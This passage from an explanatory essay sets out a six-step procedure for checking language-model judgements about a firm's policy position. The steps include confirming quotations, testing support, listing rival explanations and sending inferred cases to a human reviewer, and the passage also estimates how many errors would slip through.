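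Another way to divide the work is to use a team of agents, for instance with one model proposing explanations and another criticising them. Salimi and colleagues recommend this in their survey for future research on abduction. In the closest test on inferring positions, debate between agents lowered accuracy on Niu and Zhang's most indirect tweets. That test used an older model, and a team that checks separate pieces of evidence might do better than one that argues about a single tweet.

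### A procedure for checking positions

None of these methods makes a model's verdict on Firm A reliable enough to publish unchecked. An analyst can instead break the judgement into six steps, though some are much better supported by evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the quotation is in the source | Tested: a program can do this almost mechanically, though shortened quotations need a reader |
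| 2. Judge whether the passage establishes the claim | Tested: models catch most errors but also reject many good citations |
| 3. List rival explanations | Indirect: right answers go with fuller comparison of candidates |
| 4. Group sources that depend on one another | Follows from probability theory; programs find many duplicates but miss some |
| 5. Label the verdict "stated", "inferred" or "not established" | Reasonable: tests on databases show that models' abstentions are unreliable |
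| 6. Send inferred cases to a person | Reasonable, and in line with Kolli and colleagues' advice to use models as assistants |

The analyst should begin by writing down the exact proposition and date. The chief executive's sentence passes the first step but fails the second, because it doesn't mention the law. The analyst then lists the rival explanations, including support for the law and the lack of a settled position. A model can help with this list, but models often repeat themselves, so the analyst should ask it for explanations that make different predictions, then add any it missed. Three newspaper reports of the association's campaign count as one piece of evidence.

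The labels need definitions that the analyst sets in advance:

- "Stated" means that Firm A, or somebody with authority to speak for it, has expressed the position in a passage that passes both checks.
- "Inferred" means that no passage does so, but one explanation is much more probable than its rivals.
- "Not established" covers everything else.

Firm A's original file is labelled "not established" because the estimates for opposition were all well below the 95% threshold used earlier. A signed letter opposing the law would change the label to "stated", once the analyst had confirmed it was genuine. If the analyst instead found minutes showing that Firm A had proposed the association's campaign and paid for most of it, the right label might be "inferred", and the case would be referred to a person.

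That person should read the evidence before seeing the model's verdict, to avoid anchoring on the verdict. This precaution is sensible but untested.

The riskiest mistakes are those the support check misses, because nobody reviews them. Suppose a model labels the positions of 100 companies as "stated", and 30 of these claims go beyond their sources. If the check catches 86% of the errors, about the rate for the subtlest kinds in Leung and colleagues' test, about four of the 30 will still pass as "stated". A person should therefore also read a random sample of the "stated" cases, and all of those where an error would have serious consequences.

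These studies tested the steps separately, so they don't show how well the whole procedure works. A researcher could test it on German parties by giving a model their manifestos and speeches but hiding their Wahl-O-Mat answers. Comparing the procedure with a single direct question would show how many wrong attributions it prevents, how many correct ones it loses and how much of a person's time it takes.
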